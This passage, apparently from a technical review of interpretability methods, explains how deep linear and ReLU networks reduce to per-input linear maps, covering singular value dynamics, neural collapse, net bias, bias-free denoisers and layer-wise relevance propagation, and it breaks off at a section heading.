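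Broad distinctions come first whenever they have the larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues show that they do in data generated from a family tree, where items with a more recent common ancestor share more properties. A category can also be too faint to learn at all. In a noisy table of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties, take a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties. Its properties occur in its items with probability $p$, and everything else occurs with probability $q$. The network recovers the category only if

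$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1 .$$

When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties exceeds the threshold in a 1,000 by 1,600 table. A category of 30 items and 30 properties falls below it, so no channel of the matrix will correspond to that category.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the filter and the pattern are the same, so the problem of distractors doesn't arise. In the two-input model of the previous section, the inputs are correlated, and the pattern $\Sigma_{yx}=(1,0)$ differs from the filter $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_x^{-1}=(1,-1)$. While the weights are tiny, the term $W_2W_1\Sigma_x$ is negligible and the matrix $W_2W_1$ grows along $(1,0)$. It turns towards $(1,-1)$ only once the network's output is large enough for the distractor to cause noticeable errors. An explanation taken early in training would therefore locate the signal correctly,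 even though the network could not yet separate the signal from the distractor.

### Weight penalties can keep a mode out for good

Most training adds a penalty on large weights, which discourages complicated solutions. In a linear network this penalty can do permanently what stopping early does temporarily. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, add $\beta$ times the sum of all squared weights to the squared error. For one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, the best solution has

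$$a_\alpha=\max(s_\alpha-\beta,\;0).$$

A mode is present only if its singular value exceeds the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ adds modes one at a time, strongest first, and each one raises the rank.

With $\beta=1.2$, the four-item network keeps the all-items mode at 1.45 and the animal–plant mode at 0.53, and loses the other two. The explanations of flying and swimming are then identical, at about $(0.21,0.21,0.06,0.06)$, and more training won't separate them. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every mode, so it also shifts the surviving explanations towards what all the items share.

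In deeper networks, a mode's strength jumps from zero as $\beta$ falls. With two hidden layers and $s=1$, the best solution under Ladewig and colleagues' loss function omits the mode when $\beta$ is above about 0.40 and includes it at half its full strength just below that. The solution without the mode remains a local minimum, meaning that small changes to the weights only increase the loss. Two networks with the same data and the same penalty can therefore end up with matrices of different rank, depending on their initial weights. Ladewig and colleagues derive their exact results for unlimited data whose input correlations line up with the modes, and they offer only some numerical evidence that nonlinear networks behave similarly.

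### Two classes and one channel

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class grows but never reaches zero. The weights then converge in direction but not in value. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, find that direction for two classes and a single output whose sign gives the class. They assume that some linear rule without a bias classifies every training example correctly. They also assume that the loss at the starting weights is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero, and that the gradient there is not zero.

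Under these conditions the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. Each layer $W_k$, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix $u_kv_k^\top$. The output direction $u_k$ of each layer also aligns with the input direction $v_{k+1}$ of the next, up to sign.

The proof rests on a quantity that gradient descent conserves in the limit of infinitely small steps. For every pair of adjacent layers,

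$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$$

keeps its starting value throughout training. As the weights grow, this fixed difference becomes negligible by comparison, so the two layers must have nearly the same large singular values, along matching directions. The last layer is a single row and has rank one. The layer before it has to match, and so does the one before that, all the way down to the input. The smaller singular values do not have to vanish. Their squares have a bounded sum while the largest grows, so each layer's stable rank tends to 1 even if its exact rank stays high.

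The whole network has one output, so the product of its weight matrices is a single row and trivially has rank one. The result is more informative about the effective matrix $A$, which stops at the penultimate features. $A$ could have had many channels, but training leaves it with essentially one.

For the logistic loss, the standard choice for two classes, Ji and Telgarsky also identify the input direction of that channel. It is the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. Their result requires the nearest examples, called support vectors, to span the input space. Suppose class $a$ has examples at $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, and class $b$ at $(-1,-3)$ and $(-3,-1)$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Adding a thousand examples of class $a$ at $(9,1)$ doesn't change this direction, because they are further from the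 boundary. The explanation in this limit depends only on the support vectors, so it can look quite unlike a typical member of the class.

The theorem gives no rates, so it can't be used to predict how long a network must train to come close. The version for ordinary gradient descent requires step sizes that shrink as the weights grow. In a preliminary test on AlexNet, which has ReLUs, Ji and Telgarsky found a weaker form of the same concentration in the last three layers. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues extend the definition of alignment to networks with several outputs and study when training preserves it (*On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*).

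Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that a wide margin for the whole network doesn't guarantee a sensible classifier on top of low-rank features. They trained a nonlinear network on two classes of CIFAR-10, and its 84 penultimate features occupied only two dimensions. With other training methods, about 20 dimensions held almost all the variance. The problem arises because training keeps the bias small along with the weights. Suppose every example of class $a$ has features $(6,1)$ and every example of class $b$ has $(4,1)$. Only the first feature separates the classes, and the best boundary lies at a distance of 1 from both. Gradient descent on the logistic loss instead moves toward the weights $(1,-2.5)$ with a bias of $-2.5$, because splitting the offset between the second feature's weight and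 the bias makes the weights and bias smaller overall. The margin drops to 0.37, and the feature that is the same for both classes has the largest weight.

### From one layer to the next

*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the partial products of the weight matrices in a trained linear classifier, using two measures at each layer $l$. The compression measure $C_l$ is the spread of the features within classes divided by the spread between the class averages, so a lower value means tighter classes. The discrimination measure $D_l$ is 1 minus the largest cosine between any two class averages, so a higher value means the class averages point in more different directions.

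Their theorem covers $L$ layers and $n$ training examples per class. From each layer to the next, $C_l$ shrinks by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of each layer's leftover singular values, the ones that training did not use for the classes. The reason is a division of labour. To turn nearly perpendicular inputs of length one into class labels, the whole product needs one singular value of about $\sqrt n$ per class. The layers share this equally, so each multiplies differences between classes by about $n^{1/(2L)}$. It multiplies differences within a class by only $\varepsilon$. Squaring the ratio gives the formula.

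One of their test set-ups has three classes of ten examples, six layers and starting weights of scale 0.3. In the simplest case, the leftover singular values stay at that scale, so $\varepsilon=0.3$ and each layer shrinks $C_l$ about sixteenfold, or about a millionfold over the five layers before the classifier. The effective matrix $A$ then has three channels of strength 2.6. The other channels, which remain from the random starting weights, have strengths of about 0.002 or less and contain no information about the data.

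Wang, Li and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the discrimination measure $D_l$ rises linearly with depth. This half of the theorem is less informative, because the inputs start out nearly perpendicular and the class averages have little room to move further apart. The assumptions are also strong: the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, the layers have matching singular values, and the product of the layers is the smallest that fits the labels. Wang, Li and colleagues derive the conditions on the weights only for a special case, though in their simulations the conditions hold approximately for a wider range of networks.

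Raw photographs meet none of these conditions, but the first layers of a nonlinear network might transform them so that they do. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this with two eight-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had ReLUs throughout, and the other had three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones, the last being the classifier. After training, they fitted a new linear classifier to each layer's features and measured its accuracy on the training pictures. They also measured numerical rank, here the number of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum.

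In both networks, accuracy rose steeply over the first few layers and then stayed near its maximum, while the rank of the features rose and then fell. In the later layers, the classes tightened and moved apart whether or not those layers were linear. The hybrid network's five linear layers multiply out to one matrix that is exact for every picture. But that matrix acts on the third layer's features, so it explains a decision in terms of those features. The step from pixels to the third layer, where the classes become separable, is still nonlinear.

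### Neural collapse

The end point of this tightening has a name. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 nonlinear image classifiers, covering three architectures and seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. They observed four trends:

- The penultimate features of each class shrink towards their average.
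- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two tends to $-1/(C-1)$, which is as far apart as $C$ directions can all be.
- The class direction $w_c$ becomes proportional to the centred average of class $c$.
- The network's choice becomes the class whose average is nearest to the features.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output.

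In a linear network the third trend gives a formula for the explanation. The average features of a class are $A\bar x_c$, where $\bar x_c$ is its average input, so with $\bar x$ for the overall average

$$e_c=A^\top w_c\;\propto\;A^\top A\,(\bar x_c-\bar x)=\sum_i s_i^2\,\big(v_i\cdot(\bar x_c-\bar x)\big)\,v_i .$$

The explanation is the difference between the average input in the class and the average input overall, with each channel weighted by the square of its strength, so a channel matters if it is strong and the class differs from the rest along it.

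Full collapse also gives the class averages $C-1$ equal singular values, so all the usual measures of their effective rank equal $C-1$, the largest number of dimensions that contrasts among $C$ classes can span. The CIFAR-10 network in the first section similarly had a small number of large singular values, but those came from the Jacobian, which describes how the features respond to small changes in one picture. Neural collapse describes where the features of many pictures lie.

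Collapse is a matter of degree, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins well before the training error reaches zero. It also occurs mainly on the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, test images do not collapse the way training images do. It also describes settings where more collapse on the training set accompanies worse results on new data. A formula that assumes collapse will therefore be least reliable for explaining outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

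### Low rank with and without the class differences

A rank-one matrix is enough to explain outputs for two classes, but not for ten. If $A=s\,uv^\top$, every explanation is $e_c=s\,(u\cdot w_c)\,v$, a multiple of the same vector. In Ji and Telgarsky's network, $v$ is the direction that best separates the two classes, so the explanations lose nothing useful. But a matrix can also lose rank for reasons unrelated to the classes. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a long product of random square matrices tends towards rank one, with the other singular values falling exponentially relative to the largest. The remaining direction is then random. Some explanation rules cause a similar collapse even when the network's own matrices have many channels.

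Trained networks lose rank with depth too. Feng and colleagues measured the Jacobian from a central patch of the image to each layer in six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rank fell from layer to layer in all six, which included convolutional networks and transformers. They counted every singular value above a cutoff of at most roughly one ten-thousandth of the largest, so the lost channels were very weak.

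Feng and colleagues tested whether the surviving dimensions hold the class differences. They projected the penultimate features onto their directions of greatest variance and counted how many directions were needed to preserve 95% of the classification accuracy. It took 131 of 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 109 of 192 for ViT-T, a small transformer. Most of the class differences evidently fit into a small part of the feature space. But differences among 1,000 classes could span up to 999 dimensions, so with far fewer in use, some classes have to share dimensions.

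Feng and colleagues looked for such sharing by predicting one class's score from the scores of a few others. In ResNet-50, they approximated the "hamster" score as 0.51 times the "broccoli" score plus 0.42 times the "guinea pig" score, with smaller amounts of "mousetrap", "weasel" and "Angora rabbit". In another network, the score for "junco", a small bird, was close to −0.92 times the score for "triumphal arch". If this relation held in a linear network on inputs that span its input space, the explanation of "junco" would be about −0.92 times the explanation of "triumphal arch", and nothing in it would be specific to birds.

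The exact coefficients should be interpreted with some caution. Adding the same vector to every class direction leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the coefficients unless they sum to 1, and neither set does. Broccoli's large share may partly reflect a component common to all the scores. Repeating the analysis on scores with their average subtracted would remove that ambiguity.

Which differences are worth keeping also depends on what the network is for. The compression that Wang, Li and colleagues describe removes variation within the training classes, which a later task may need. In their transfer experiments, features taken from before the final layers were less compressed and worked better on new tasks. A network trained to tell dogs from cats can drop whatever separates a spaniel from a terrier without losing accuracy, but its matrix then can't be used to explain a choice between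 the two breeds.

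## ReLU networks: a different matrix for each input

On any one input, a layer of ReLUs only sets some of its units to zero, and the rest is matrix multiplication. Let $D_l(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is active on input $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is inactive. If $m$ such layers have no biases, the penultimate features are

$$h = D_m(x)W_m\cdots D_2(x)W_2\,D_1(x)W_1\,x = A_x\,x .$$

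Multiplying $W_l$ by $D_l(x)$ sets the rows of inactive units to zero. The product $A_x$ is the frozen map, and it gives the class explanation $e_c=A_x^\top w_c$ for the input $x$.

The derivation comes from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues, which also covers the other common parts of an image classifier. Convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which many entries are zero or repeated. Max pooling keeps the largest of a group of numbers, so on a given input it deletes rows much as a ReLU does.

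A frozen map is valid for every input that activates the same units. A unit in the first layer is active when the dot product of its row with $x$ is positive, which is true on one side of a flat boundary through the input space. As long as no first-layer unit switches, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of $x$, so the second layer's boundaries are also flat, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The inputs that share one pattern of active units therefore form a region with flat sides, called a linear region. Inside the region, their shared matrix is also the Jacobian.

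### An absolute value from two units

The smallest useful example computes the distance between two numbers:

$$f(x)=|x_1-x_2|=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\operatorname{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

It has two hidden units and an output direction of $(1,1)$. When $x_1$ is larger, only the first unit is active, and when $x_2$ is larger, only the second:

$$A_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{if } x_1>x_2,\qquad A_x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{if } x_1<x_2 .$$

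The explanation of the output is $(1,-1)$ when $x_1>x_2$ and $(-1,1)$ when $x_1<x_2$. For the input $(3,1)$ the contributions are 3 and −1, and for $(1,3)$ they are −1 and 3. Each pair adds up to the correct output of 2.

Averaging the explanations over many inputs can misrepresent the network as a whole. If a share $p$ of the inputs has $x_1>x_2$, the average is $(2p-1)\,(1,-1)$. With $p=\tfrac12$ it is $(0,0)$, which would suggest that neither input matters, although the output depends only on these two inputs. The zero is correct as the average effect of raising $x_1$ slightly on every input, because the output rises on half of them and falls by the same amount on the other half.

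Averaging products of weights instead of the weights themselves avoids the cancellation. On both sides of the line,

$$e\,e^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the average is this same matrix, and its only channel points along $(1,-1)$. It shows that the output depends on the difference between the inputs, but not which sign the difference has on a given input.

### Crossing a boundary

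The frozen map predicts the effect of a change only if the changed input stays in the same region. At $(3,1)$, raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, as the weight of −1 predicts. Raising $x_2$ by 4 should then lower the output to −2, but the output at $(3,5)$ is still 2. Deleting a pixel or a patch to test an explanation is usually a large change of this kind, so a correctly computed frozen map can still fail a deletion test.

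Two nearly identical inputs can also have opposite explanations. The inputs $(3.01,\,3)$ and $(3,\,3.01)$ both give an output of 0.01, but the contributions are 3.01 and −3 for the first, and −3 and 3.01 for the second.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose two regions differ only in whether one hidden unit is on. Let $r$ be that unit's weights on the inputs, carried back through the layers below it, and let $c$ be its effect on the features, carried forward through the layers above it. Switching the unit on adds the rank-one matrix $c\,r^\top$ to the frozen map. At the boundary $r^\top x=0$, so the features do not jump, but the weights change by $c\,r^\top$ between inputs on opposite sides, however close together they are. A sudden change in an explanation therefore doesn't imply a sudden change in the network's output.

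A network with $H$ hidden units, in one layer or several, has $2^H$ possible patterns of active and inactive units, and so at most $2^H$ frozen maps. Most patterns may never occur. In the absolute-value network, the two units cannot both be active. But 12,000 units allow up to about $10^{3612}$ patterns, so every picture in a dataset could easily have its own matrix.

### Stacking the maps of a whole dataset

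Wang and colleagues measure how much the maps vary over a dataset. For one output, they take the row of weights on the inputs at each of the $n$ data points and stack these rows into the extended data Jacobian matrix, which has one column per input coordinate. For 10,000 validation pictures from CIFAR-10, there are ten such matrices, one per class, each 10,000 by 3,072.

To score a network, they divide the singular values of each matrix by the largest one, keep the top tenth and add them up, then average the sums over the ten classes. If all the singular values were equal, the score would be about 307. Networks with 12,000 hidden units, divided among one to four layers, had these results:

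| Hidden layers | Score | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 53.94% |
| 2 | 13.94 | 54.23% |
| 3 | 16.58 | 56.06% |
| 4 | 21.40 | 56.34% |

Greater depth more than tripled the score and raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. All four networks have the same upper limit of $2^{12{,}000}$ maps, so the limit does not explain the difference. A convolutional network reached a score of 59.65 and an accuracy of 73.77%.

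This spectrum shows how the weights for a single class vary from picture to picture. The SVD of one frozen map from pixels to the ten scores instead shows how the weights for different classes overlap on one picture, and that map has at most ten channels. An anonymous reviewer for ICML, which published the paper, pointed out that a purely linear network has the same explanation for every input. All the rows of its stack are therefore identical, and the stack has rank one, however many channels the network's own matrix has. Dividing by the largest singular value then gives all linear networks the same spectrum, regardless of how well they perform.

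Wang and colleagues take a spectrum with a single component to mean that the function is linear. The absolute-value network is a counterexample. Every row of its stack is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, so the stack has rank one and the same score as the linear function $x_1-x_2$. Subtracting the average row first would distinguish the two if inputs fall equally often on both sides of the line $x_1=x_2$, because the linear function's stack would become zero and the absolute-value network's would not change. The stacks also describe each class score separately, so some of the variation they capture may be common to all ten scores and have no effect on which class the network predicts.

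Networks with higher scores were also more accurate in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, including some between networks of identical design. A shallow network trained on the ordinary labels scored 33.7 and was 62.3% accurate. A network of the same design trained to imitate the outputs of a large convolutional network scored 73.6 and, by coincidence, was 73.6% accurate. But combining the two-, three- and four-layer networks from the experiments above into an ensemble raised accuracy to 57.60%, higher than any of them alone, while the score fell to 8.75. An ensemble's frozen map is the average of its members' maps, and averaging weakens whatever differs between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score measures the complexity of the function, which an ensemble reduces.

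They also tried to raise the score by adding a reward for large singular values in each layer's weight matrix, because finding the singular values of the whole stack during training would have taken too much computation. In a three-layer network, the reward raised the score from 16.58 to 26.44 and validation accuracy from 56.06% to 57.28%. Dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off units during training, raised the score only to 17.50 but raised accuracy more, to 57.88%. On test data, the reward did better than dropout on one of three datasets. Networks with a more varied set of maps often perform well, but these results give little reason to think that the variety is the cause.

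### When the bias does the work

Most networks have biases. With the pattern of active units fixed, each bias passes through the remaining layers like any other number, and the sum of what arrives at the output is a vector $b_x$, called the net bias:

$$f(x)=A_x x+b_x .$$

Here $A_x$ covers the whole network, from input to output. In a linear network the net bias is the same for every input, so comparing the input with a baseline removes it. In a ReLU network the net bias changes from region to region, because the pattern of active units determines which biases reach the output.

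The net bias can even contain the whole answer. The function

$$g(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=3$ both units are active, their weights on $x$ cancel, and the frozen map is 0. The output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. Comparing with the baseline $x'=0$ doesn't help, since the output differs by 1 and the frozen map still accounts for none of the difference. Yet the output is 1 only because $x$ is large. The input acted by switching units on, and the frozen map treats the switches as given.

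Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, measured how much this matters in trained classifiers. For every test picture, they computed $A_x x$ and $b_x$ and classified the picture using each one alone.

| Network and dataset | Whole network | $A_x x$ alone | $b_x$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 97.9% | 18.3% |
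| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 36.7% | 33.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

The frozen map accounts for nearly all of the output for the digits, but the net bias $b_x$ accounts for most of it in the ResNets. The network's biases are fixed after training, so $b_x$ can identify the class only through the pattern of active units, as in $g$. A heat map of the contributions $(e_c)_i\,x_i$ for these ResNets is exact, but it covers only part of the score, and that part alone would usually choose the wrong class.

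The exact percentages depend on which pixel value counts as zero, because changing it shifts part of the score between $A_x x$ and $b_x$. Li and colleagues trace the net bias in the convolutional networks to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output and adds a constant. They suggest training without this step.

Removing every additive constant makes the frozen map complete, so that $f(x)=A_x x$. The price is a restriction on what the network can compute. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ doesn't change the sign of anything that enters a ReLU, so the active units stay the same and

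$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

In a network without biases, doubling all the pixel values doubles all the scores and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Such a network can't represent a function like $g$, which levels off. For image classification, removing the biases seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, in line with the small losses that *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* reports. In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) trained a modified ResNet-18 without biases on CIFAR-10 and reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the standard version.

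Removing biases is not always enough to make the Jacobian times the input equal the network's output. Their network also replaces ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth curves of a similar shape. Doubling the input to a GELU does not exactly double its output, so the equality may not hold. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of zero, preserves the equality.

### Image denoisers without biases

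The most detailed study of individual frozen maps concerns networks that remove noise from photographs. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on pictures with random noise added to each pixel. The noise level is its standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. For a noisy picture $y$ the network's output is

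$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y .$$

In networks with biases, the net bias $b_y$ was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly beyond them, where performance also collapsed. Mohan and colleagues then removed all the additive constants and retrained the networks. These performed as well as the originals within the training range and far better outside it. One network trained on noise levels up to 10 still worked well at 90. The decomposition had suggested that the net bias was the problem, and removing the constants confirmed it, although Mohan and colleagues say that their results do not fully explain why the bias-free networks generalise.

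Without the bias, $f(y)=A_y y$, and each row of $A_y$ lists the weights that produce one pixel of the cleaned picture. These weights compute a local average. In a smooth area they spread over the neighbouring pixels, and near an edge they stay on one side, which avoids blurring it. They spread further when there is more noise. The networks learned this behaviour from examples, whereas older denoising methods had it by design.

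Mohan and colleagues also computed the SVD of $A_y$ for patches of 40 by 40 pixels, where the input and output both have 1,600 dimensions. Most of the singular values were close to zero. For the rest, the input direction $v_i$ and the output direction $u_i$ were nearly the same. Displayed as pictures, these directions resembled features of the photograph, while those with singular values near zero looked like shapeless noise. The network therefore acts roughly as a projection, keeping the part of the noisy picture that lies in a low-dimensional subspace adapted to the picture and discarding the rest.

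Here the output is a picture whose coordinates are pixels, and rescaling them would change what the network does. The singular values therefore don't depend on an arbitrary choice of feature coordinates, unlike those of a classifier's matrix.

To count the dimensions that survive, Mohan and colleagues use an effective dimension. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel also has variance $\sigma^2$ along each input direction $v_i$. Channel $i$ multiplies it by $s_i$, so the variance that gets through all the channels is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives

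$$d=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

For an exact projection, each $s_i$ is 0 or 1 and $d$ is the number of dimensions kept. On average, $d$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The subspaces were also nested, in that more than 95% of the subspace used at a high noise level lay inside the one used at a lower level. As the noise increases, the network drops the features it can no longer distinguish from noise and keeps the others.

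The clean picture lies almost entirely within the subspace, so the remaining error comes mainly from the noise within it, and the mean squared error is about $\sigma^2 d$. If $d$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, the error is proportional to $\sigma$, so doubling the noise level should double the error, whereas the error would quadruple if the subspace were fixed. The measured performance agrees with this prediction. The argument is only approximate because it treats $A_y$ as independent of the noise, which in fact helps determine which units are active.

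An effective dimension of this kind is hard to interpret when the singular values are much larger than 1. Thiry and Guth's network, which can also remove noise, has a symmetric Jacobian, so its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For one noisy picture, the largest three were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03, and their squares alone would add about 16 to the effective dimension. The corresponding directions resemble large-scale features of the picture, as in Mohan and colleagues' networks, but this network amplifies them, so it is not simply projecting.

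Mohan and colleagues caution that their interpretation is very local, and they leave the network's global behaviour to future work. A small change to the picture switches some units on or off, which changes the matrix. The matrices differ between pictures, though their spectra share the same regularities.

### Recovering known effects from many maps

Averaging the maps is one way to get a global description, and simulated data offer a way to check it, because the true effects are known. Bell, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network*, tried this at the biology company Arcadia Science. They used a simulated population of 10,000 individuals with 64 loci, or positions in the genome. Each locus $i$ has one of two variants, coded as $x_i=1$ or $x_i=-1$, and interacts with at most one partner $j$. A trait has the value

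$$P=\sum_i\left(\beta_i x_i+\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the effect of the locus on its own and $\beta_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction. There were five traits, ranging from one with no interactions to one in which the separate effects explained only 12% of the variation.

A network with two hidden layers, leaky ReLUs and no biases learned to predict all five traits, accounting for at least 97% of the variation in each among individuals held back from training. Bell and colleagues computed a frozen map for each of these individuals. If the network has learned the formula, they expect the weight of locus $i$ to be

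$$\beta_i+\beta_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Multiplying each weight by its $x_i$ and adding the products gives back $P$. The two variants are equally common at every locus, so $x_j$ averages to zero and the average weight should be $\beta_i$. The averages closely matched the true $\beta_i$ for all five traits.

The interactions cancel in the average for the same reason that the two sides of the absolute value do. For the trait with the most interactions, a linear model built from the average weights could explain at most about 12% of the variation, compared with the network's 97%. The cancellation also requires the two variants at the partner locus to be equally common. If $x_j=1$ in 90% of individuals, the average weight would be $\beta_i+0.8\,\beta_{ij}$, which mixes the locus's own effect with the interaction.

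The individual maps still contain the interactions. The variance of locus $i$'s weight across individuals should be $\beta_{ij}^2$, so a locus whose weight varies a lot must interact with something, though the variance doesn't identify the partner. To find it, Bell and colleagues compared the average weight of each locus between individuals with $x_j=1$ and individuals with $x_j=-1$, for every $j$. Half the difference estimates $\beta_{ij}$. Across all 2,016 pairs of loci, the estimates closely followed the true values but were about 0.86 times as large. Bell and colleagues suspect the penalty on large weights during training caused the shrinkage.

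Even a perfect map of this kind would mispredict how the trait would change if an individual had the other variant at one locus. Each interaction appears twice in the formula, once for each partner, so changing $x_i$ from −1 to 1 changes the trait by $2\beta_i+4\beta_{ij}x_j$. The frozen map predicts $2\beta_i+2\beta_{ij}x_j$ because it holds the partner's weight fixed, although that weight also depends on $x_i$.

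Real data would be noisier. Bell and colleagues repeated the experiment with random noise making up three quarters of the variation in each trait. The average weights still followed the true separate effects but were only about 0.45 times as large. The interaction estimates included many false positives. Training 25 networks and averaging their estimates removed most of these, since the networks made different errors. For one trait, the network's predictions were less accurate than the separate effects alone would have allowed. This suggested that the network had learned nothing about interactions, but the frozen maps still contained them.

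### More numbers than the network has

Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, describe the method as exchanging an extremely difficult mathematical problem for a challenging data problem. Writing out the maps makes each prediction easier to explain, but the full set can be larger than the network it came from. For the 10,000 validation pictures of CIFAR-10, the frozen maps from pixels to class scores contain 307 million numbers, while each network in Wang and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized networks had 46 million weights.

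The other Arcadia study, *From black box to glass box* (2025), deals with this by grouping the inputs. It uses measurements of human bone marrow cells to train a network to perform UMAP, a method that places each cell on a flat plot so that cells with similar gene activity are close together. Each cell has its own frozen map, which gives each gene's contribution to the cell's two coordinates.

Here the frozen map differs from the Jacobian. Four of the network's layers divide their activations by the activations' standard deviation, so scaling the input by a positive number has practically no effect on the output. The true Jacobian times the input is therefore practically zero, and so is the sum of the contributions computed from it. *From black box to glass box* holds each standard deviation at its value for the given cell, and the resulting map reproduces the cell's position. Language models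 also need their normalization held fixed in this way.

To compare cell types, the study measures the size of each gene's contribution in each cell as a share of the cell's total, then averages these shares over all cells of a type. Because the average uses only sizes, opposite contributions don't cancel, and a gene that moves some cells left and others right still gets a high value. However, the average doesn't show which way the gene moves any of the cells.

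## Relevance propagation: why products of positive matrices lose the class

The frozen map of a ReLU network gives exact contributions, but these often look speckled when drawn as pictures. To get cleaner pictures, researchers have changed the rule for passing a score back through the layers, and many of the new rules keep only positive contributions. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but in a deep network they are nearly the same for every class.

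### Passing a score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts from the score of one class. It divides this score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's amount, its relevance, among the units one layer further down, until all the relevance is on the pixels. Let $z_{ij}=w_{ji}x_i$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The simplest rule, LRP-z, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

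$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

The fractions for each unit $j$ sum to 1, so the total relevance is the same at every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the frozen map's contributions $(e_c)_i\,x_i$, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Most software adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

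The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions. With $z^+_{ij}=\max(z_{ij},0)$, it becomes

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

The αβ rule includes both signs but gives more weight to the positive ones. With $z^-_{ij}=\min(z_{ij},0)$,

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}-\beta\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_k z^-_{kj}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the $z^+$ rule again. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

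The three-input network of the first section shows what the $z^+$ rule does. For the input $(3,1,2)$, the hidden units are 6 and 4, and the features are 10 and 1. All of these are positive, so adding ReLUs would change nothing.

| | Class a | Class b |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 11 | 9 |
| LRP-z | (6, 1, 4) | (6, −1, 4) |
| $z^+$ rule | (5.90, 1.17, 3.93) | (4.86, 0.90, 3.24) |
| $z^+$ rule, as shares of the score | 53.6%, 10.6%, 35.8% | 54.0%, 10.0%, 36.0% |

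Only input 2 affects the choice between the classes. LRP-z gives it opposite signs for the two classes, while the $z^+$ rule gives it a positive and almost equal share of each score. The two classes' maps should be somewhat similar, because inputs 1 and 3 add the same amounts to both scores. But after only three layers, the cosine between the maps is 0.9999 under the $z^+$ rule, compared with 0.96 for the exact contributions.

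### The shrinking cone

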